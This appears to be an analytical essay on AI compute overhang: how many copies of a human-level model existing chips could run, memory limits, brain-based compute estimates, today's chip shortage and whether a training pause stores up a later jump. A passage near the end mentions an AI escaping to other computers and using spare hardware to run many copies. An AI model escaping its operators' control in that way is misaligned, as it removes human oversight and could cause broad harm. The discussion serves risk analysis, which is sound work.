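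The two results differ mainly because 24,000 H100s are far more than are needed to train a model of this size. They could do the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training in about 8 days at 40% of their peak speed. A developer of a frontier model would instead train a larger model on such a cluster for months, and could then run closer to 100,000 copies than a million.

The number of copies of a model that its training hardware could run rises with the amount of training. In a discussion at AI Impacts, one commenter guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs and could run it on about eight. If developers triple both a model's size and its training text, training takes nine times as much computation, but running the model takes only three times as much. Reinforcement learning also raises the number of copies, because it adds to the training computation without making the model larger.

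Developers also have many more chips than they use for one training run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would occupy about 146,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, about twelve times as many. If it gave all of them to a new model, the number of copies would rise from 100,000 to about 1.2 million. A large company could therefore reach devrandom's figure even with a frontier model, although its chips are already being used for other work.

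### Memory and long tasks

All these figures assume that the chips do arithmetic as efficiently when generating text as when training. In the comments on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, Jacob Cannell objected that memory would run out first. All copies on a server can share the model's weights, but each needs its own KV cache for the text it is working on.

devrandom asked whether training didn't need the same extra memory. Cannell replied that training processes all the tokens of a text together, whereas a chip that generates text can stay busy only by working on many texts at once. He put the necessary number at up to 1,000 on an H100. By the roofline rule it is about 300 with 16-bit weights, which is still a lot of caches to hold.

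Llama 3 70B, for example, stores about 0.33 MB per token in its KV cache at 16 bits per number. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, and the weights take up 140 GB, which leaves 500 GB for caches. The next table shows how many copies 3,000 such servers could run with each copy generating 40 tokens per second.

| Text that each copy keeps in memory | KV cache per copy | Copies on 24,000 H100s | What sets the limit |
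|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.33 GB | 1.2 million | arithmetic |
| 8,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | about 570,000 | memory |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | about 36,000 | memory |

With long texts, memory cuts the number of copies by a factor of more than 30. Memory bandwidth sets nearly the same limit in the last row. The loss is smaller today because Nvidia's newer chips have more memory and later models have smaller caches. Kimi K2.6, for example, needs 35 KB per token, about a ninth as much. Cannell expected the loss to be much larger for AGI. A million copies of a model with 100 trillion parameters would need about 10 million GPUs, even if each copy's cache were only 1% of the size of the weights.

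Another commenter thought Cannell exaggerated. Judging by what AI companies charge, generating a token costs perhaps 3 to 10 times as much as reading one, which would reduce 100,000 copies to between 10,000 and 35,000. Cannell answered that these prices reflect customers' short prompts, and that agents with long memories would be more expensive. Later measurements support him on this point. Epoch AI's estimate of the total throughput of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips fell 40-fold, to 500 million tokens per second, when prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. That is still enough for 10 million copies at 50 tokens per second, although those chips belong to many companies.

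### How much work the copies could do

Cannell put human thought at roughly 9 tokens per second. By that measure, 5.2 million tokens per second would equal the thinking of about 580,000 people at once. But a model that reasons at length or tries several approaches might need ten times as many tokens as a person to solve the same problem. In that case, the same output would equal the thinking of about 58,000 people, and a copy generating 50 tokens per second would solve the problem more slowly than a person.

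*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, imagines 200,000 copies of an expert programmer that think 30 times as fast as a human. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* uses this as its example of an AI company whose models do most of the research. If human speed is 9 tokens per second, those copies would generate 54 million tokens per second, ten times as many as the fleet in the basic calculation. The story gives the leading company seven times as much computing power as it had when Redwood Research was writing, so 54 million is the right order of magnitude for a company that devotes its whole fleet to research.

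Many copies of an AI may not be smarter than one copy. devrandom expected a million AGIs to form what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, a group whose combined abilities far exceed any person's. The copies have identical weights, so anything one learns through further training can be copied to all the others at once. Several commenters were less sure. One pointed out that combining many calls to GPT-4 had brought only small gains, and expected copies to work like a human organisation, which gets more done than one person but isn't much more intelligent. Others noted that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that the world already has 8 billion human minds.

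devrandom replied that most of those people are busy keeping civilisation running, while the copies could all work on improving AI. One commenter found this unconvincing. If AI research were the most valuable thing for a million extra minds to do, he asked, why were so few people doing it already? Part of the answer may be that researchers are scarce and take decades to train, which would not be true of copies. But research on AI also needs experiments, and the copies would compete with those experiments for the same chips.

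### The brain as a measure of computing needs

The second version of the argument depends on an estimate of the minimum computation human-level AI would need. Most such estimates start from the human brain because it is the only working example of human-level intelligence.

Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its main method counts the signals that pass between brain cells at contact points called synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

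Carlsmith compared this with three other methods. One scales up from computer models of the retina or the visual cortex. Another calculates an upper limit from the energy the brain uses and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit. The third, which he covered only briefly, is based on how much data the parts of the brain exchange. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

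The table divides the peak 8-bit speed of existing hardware by these figures. It uses the middle estimate of 11 million H100-equivalents for gaming GPUs and the mid-2026 total of 32 million for AI chips.

| FLOP/s to match one brain | Brains per RTX 5090 | All gaming GPUs | All AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 84 | 2.2 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.8 | 22 million | 64 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.008 | 220,000 | 640,000 |
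| 10²¹ | almost none | 22 | 64 |

At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, existing gaming cards alone can do enough arithmetic for 22 million human-level minds. Ten V100s would match one brain. They cost about $100,000 when he wrote and now cost about $600 second-hand. Near the top of his range, even all the world's AI chips could run only a few dozen such minds, so his estimates do little to settle whether a new AI system would find enough hardware.

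These figures cover only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumed that a computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and warned that his figures could not show that a particular machine would match the brain. He also stressed that the right software might be very hard to create. The figures are more useful for ruling out the claim that human-level AI would need an impossible amount of computing power than for predicting how many copies would run.

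### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, went much further, giving a 75% chance that one gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090 card, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. By human level he meant the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate was for about three years after the method for building AGI became widely known, when programmers had had time to make it efficient.

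Byrnes's estimate of the arithmetic starts from Carlsmith's but uses the lower figures, 10¹⁴ synapses and about 1 FLOP per signal. He argued that even this is too high, because a machine can do what brain cells do without imitating them. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, home computers running at 25 MHz could imitate the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 MHz, well enough for people to play its games, but a programmer who wanted a perfect imitation struggled to get it to run on a 3,000 MHz PC. Byrnes therefore considered 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 does 0.83 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

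Byrnes thought an adult's brain holds only about 10 GB of information. If the brain instead stores something at each of its 100 trillion synapses, an AI of the same design might need 100 TB. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, such as grammar and facts about celebrities, and that this would compress to about 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold 100 billion bits, or about 10 GB. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years gives about the same total. An RTX 4090 could read that much data 100 times per second.

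In 2024 Byrnes raised this limit to 100 GB, but kept his probabilities. He made the correction because Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which alone might take 3 GB or more. The RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, so most of the 100 GB would have to sit in the computer's main memory. An ordinary desktop reads main memory at about 80 GB per second, so reading all 100 GB at that speed would take more than a second. The design could still work if the AI used only a small part of its knowledge for each thought, as a mixture-of-experts model does. Byrnes believes that human memory works this way, because people often fail to recall something until a hint reminds them of it.

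Other estimates differ from his by very large factors. In January 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. About 1,400 RTX 5090s could supply that when multiplying 16-bit numbers and summing the results in 32-bit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would not be surprised if people eventually, perhaps after centuries, got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995.

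Cannell, who commented on a draft, thought an AGI would need about 1,000 GPUs to have enough memory. He believed the brain's connections can't be compressed enough to fit on fewer without much more arithmetic. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one person argued that the brain uses larger and sparser circuits than a language model, and that these take less computation. Another replied that many neuroscientists would dispute the comparison.

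Sparse circuits would be a serious problem for a graphics card. If each of 10¹⁴ signals per second used a different one-byte stored number, the card would have to read 100,000 GB per second, a hundred times as much as the RTX 4090 can. Matrix multiplication avoids this problem by using each number many times. Byrnes's conclusion depends on finding a version of the brain's method that also reuses its stored numbers, and no one knows whether one exists.

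### Training the efficient design, and finding it

A gaming card that could run a human-level AI might not be able to train it. But brains need surprisingly little training, since 20 years of learning take about 20 times as much computation as one year of adult work. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the same ratio at several hundred million for current AI methods extended to human level.

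This difference determines who could train such a system. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, twenty years of learning come to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, about what it took to train INTELLECT-1 in 2024. About 160 RTX 5090s running at a quarter of their peak speed could do that much computation in three months. With a ratio of 300 million, training would take nearly 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. Today's language models fall between the two. Training the model with 15 trillion training tokens takes as much computation as running one copy at 50 tokens per second for about 28,000 years.

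Byrnes had no good explanation for the gap, and he doubted it mattered much for regulation. Even if only a few companies could afford to train an AGI, somebody would eventually leak its weights, and adapting a finished model takes much less computation than training one.

Nobody has a design like the one Byrnes describes. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revisits a scenario that AI theorists often discussed a decade or two earlier, in which a small team with very little hardware builds a system that becomes superhuman within weeks. A commenter saw no reason to expect a design much better than language models in the next five or ten years, because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm. Someone replied that computing power on the scale of the brain had only recently become cheap enough for many people to experiment with.

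That reply is somewhat persuasive, since AlexNet also wasn't developed until the experiments became practical for researchers. But AlexNet's designers improved an algorithm from the 1980s that already worked on small images. There is no similar working algorithm to build on for a design that learns as efficiently as a child, so no one knows when such a design might be developed.

The new design might also suit different chips. In *Hardware Hedging*, Gwern considers AI methods that work mostly in sequence, where each step needs the result of the last. These might run best on something like a scientific supercomputer, or even on a few CPUs at the highest possible clock speed, and most of a GPU data center would be useless for a single training run. Such methods would favour ordinary computers over AI chips and make little use of the parallel arithmetic that accounts for nearly all the capacity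 in the table above.

### The chips are already busy

In the 2010 argument, the hardware is lying around when the software arrives. Today AI companies buy the best chips available and fill them with work. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, argues that AI did have an overhang at first, but mainly in factories. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs per year, mostly for games, and they could quickly switch production to AI chips. They did so, and he says that the world's AI computing capacity now doubles every seven months. (He also says it has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. At that doubling rate it would have grown about 170-fold.)

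Demand has grown even faster. Newman reports that rental prices for four-year-old H100s had been falling but have started to soar, because customers want every chip they can get. In April 2026, Albergotti wrote in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several frontier labs feared they had bought too little capacity. According to one forecast that Newman cites, AI will take more than half of the world's production of computer memory in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Switching factories from other products to AI will soon add much less to the supply of AI hardware.

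A large part of this demand comes from agents. A software engineer running several agents can use more tokens in a day than a casual chatbot user does in a year. Ojha says in *The Compute Crunch*, a newsletter article, that OpenAI's traffic from outside programs rose from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens per minute in about five months. If that is right, the later figure is 250 million tokens per second, nearly 50 times the output of the 100,000 copies. Many of these tokens are probably prompts, which take less computation to process, and small models handle some of the traffic. Still, AI companies already run the equivalent of very many copies, and a new model would mostly replace older ones on the same chips.

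The case for a sudden jump is weaker if the previous model was nearly as good and millions of copies of it were already at work. The new model would then improve the quality of the work by one step, but it would not create a new workforce. The jump would be large only if the new model could do something important that its predecessor could not.

In that case, busy chips would be only a temporary obstacle, because whoever owned the model could outbid other users. Eight B200s rent for about $50 per hour and can generate about 24,700 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is enough to run almost 500 copies at 50 tokens per second each, for about 10 cents per copy per hour. A larger model processing long texts might cost a hundred times as much and still be cheaper than many human experts. Prices would rise as the owner bought more capacity, but many current uses would become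 unprofitable long before expert work did.

There is also plenty of computing capacity that AI developers could compete for. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's total, but they use much of their share to serve cloud customers and run recommendation systems. A developer that owns such chips could reassign them without asking anyone, while one that rents them would have to wait for contracts to end or pay other customers to give up their chips.

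Better software can also free up capacity on chips that are already fully used. Newman says that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold per year. At that rate, a fleet that could run 100,000 copies of a model could run a million equally capable copies a year later. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems able to do all AI research might speed up such gains enough to overcome diminishing returns. If so, existing chips would become much more useful. But people have so far responded to cheaper tokens by using many more of them, so the shortage has continued.

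### Does a pause store up a later jump?

Some people use the overhang as an argument against slowing down AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that getting to AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower, because the compute overhang would be smaller (quoted in Byrnes). This follows Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning that the longer developers wait, the more hardware will be available to the first AGI.

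According to Epoch AI, AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold per year and the largest training runs are growing about fivefold. Suppose governments froze the size of training runs for two years while companies kept buying chips to run existing models. Capacity would grow about 11-fold in that time, so when the freeze ended, developers could immediately make their next runs 11 times as large. Without the freeze, runs would have reached that size after about 18 months and grown 25-fold by the end of the two years.

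In this example, the largest run after the pause is never larger than it would have been without one. But developers skip the models in between, so everyone else loses the chance to test and adapt to them. Whether the pause makes things safer therefore depends on whether the danger comes from how capable AI is at a given date or from how fast it changes. It also depends on how people use the two extra years. If they find better safety methods in that time, a sharp jump afterwards may be worth accepting. A government could also avoid most of the jump by raising the limit gradually.

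The size of the jump depends on whether chips keep improving during the pause. If investors lost interest and capacity only doubled in two years, the jump would be twofold instead of 11-fold. But if the pause covered only new training, companies could still make money from existing models, so most of the demand for chips would probably remain.

The commenter at AI Impacts who compared GPT-4's training fleet with the eight GPUs needed to run it worried that limiting training without limiting chips would widen the gap between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware available to run it. An AI that escaped to other computers would then have more room. He added that the gap may already be so large that this hardly matters. Another participant agreed that small changes in the gap were unimportant, and replied that what matters is the cost of running a dangerous model at all, since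 one training run could take the world from having no such model to having one that anyone with the weights can run many times.

Byrnes rejects the argument for haste for a different reason. If a gaming card from 2023 is enough for AGI, the hardware is already all over the world, and hurrying won't prevent an overhang that has existed for years. Altman's reasoning works only if current hardware is barely adequate, so that a few years of chip progress make a large difference. That may be true of models trained by current methods, but probably not of a far more efficient design.

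Rushing to build AI also increases the supply of hardware. Spending by AI companies is now the main reason for the rapid growth in AI chips, and Newman credits Altman's early pursuit of data-center deals with securing plenty of capacity for OpenAI. Each success brings in money for more chips, so faster progress in AI can mean that more chips, not fewer, exist when the first AGI arrives. This was less obvious in 2010, when Shulman and Sandberg could treat hardware growth as independent of AI.

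A short pause by one company would be a poor test of any of this. At 3.3-fold growth per year, the world's AI capacity grows by only about 5% in two weeks. The company can still use its chips to serve customers, and its competitors keep training models. To measure a catch-up effect, researchers would need an industry-wide pause of a year or more while chip production continued.
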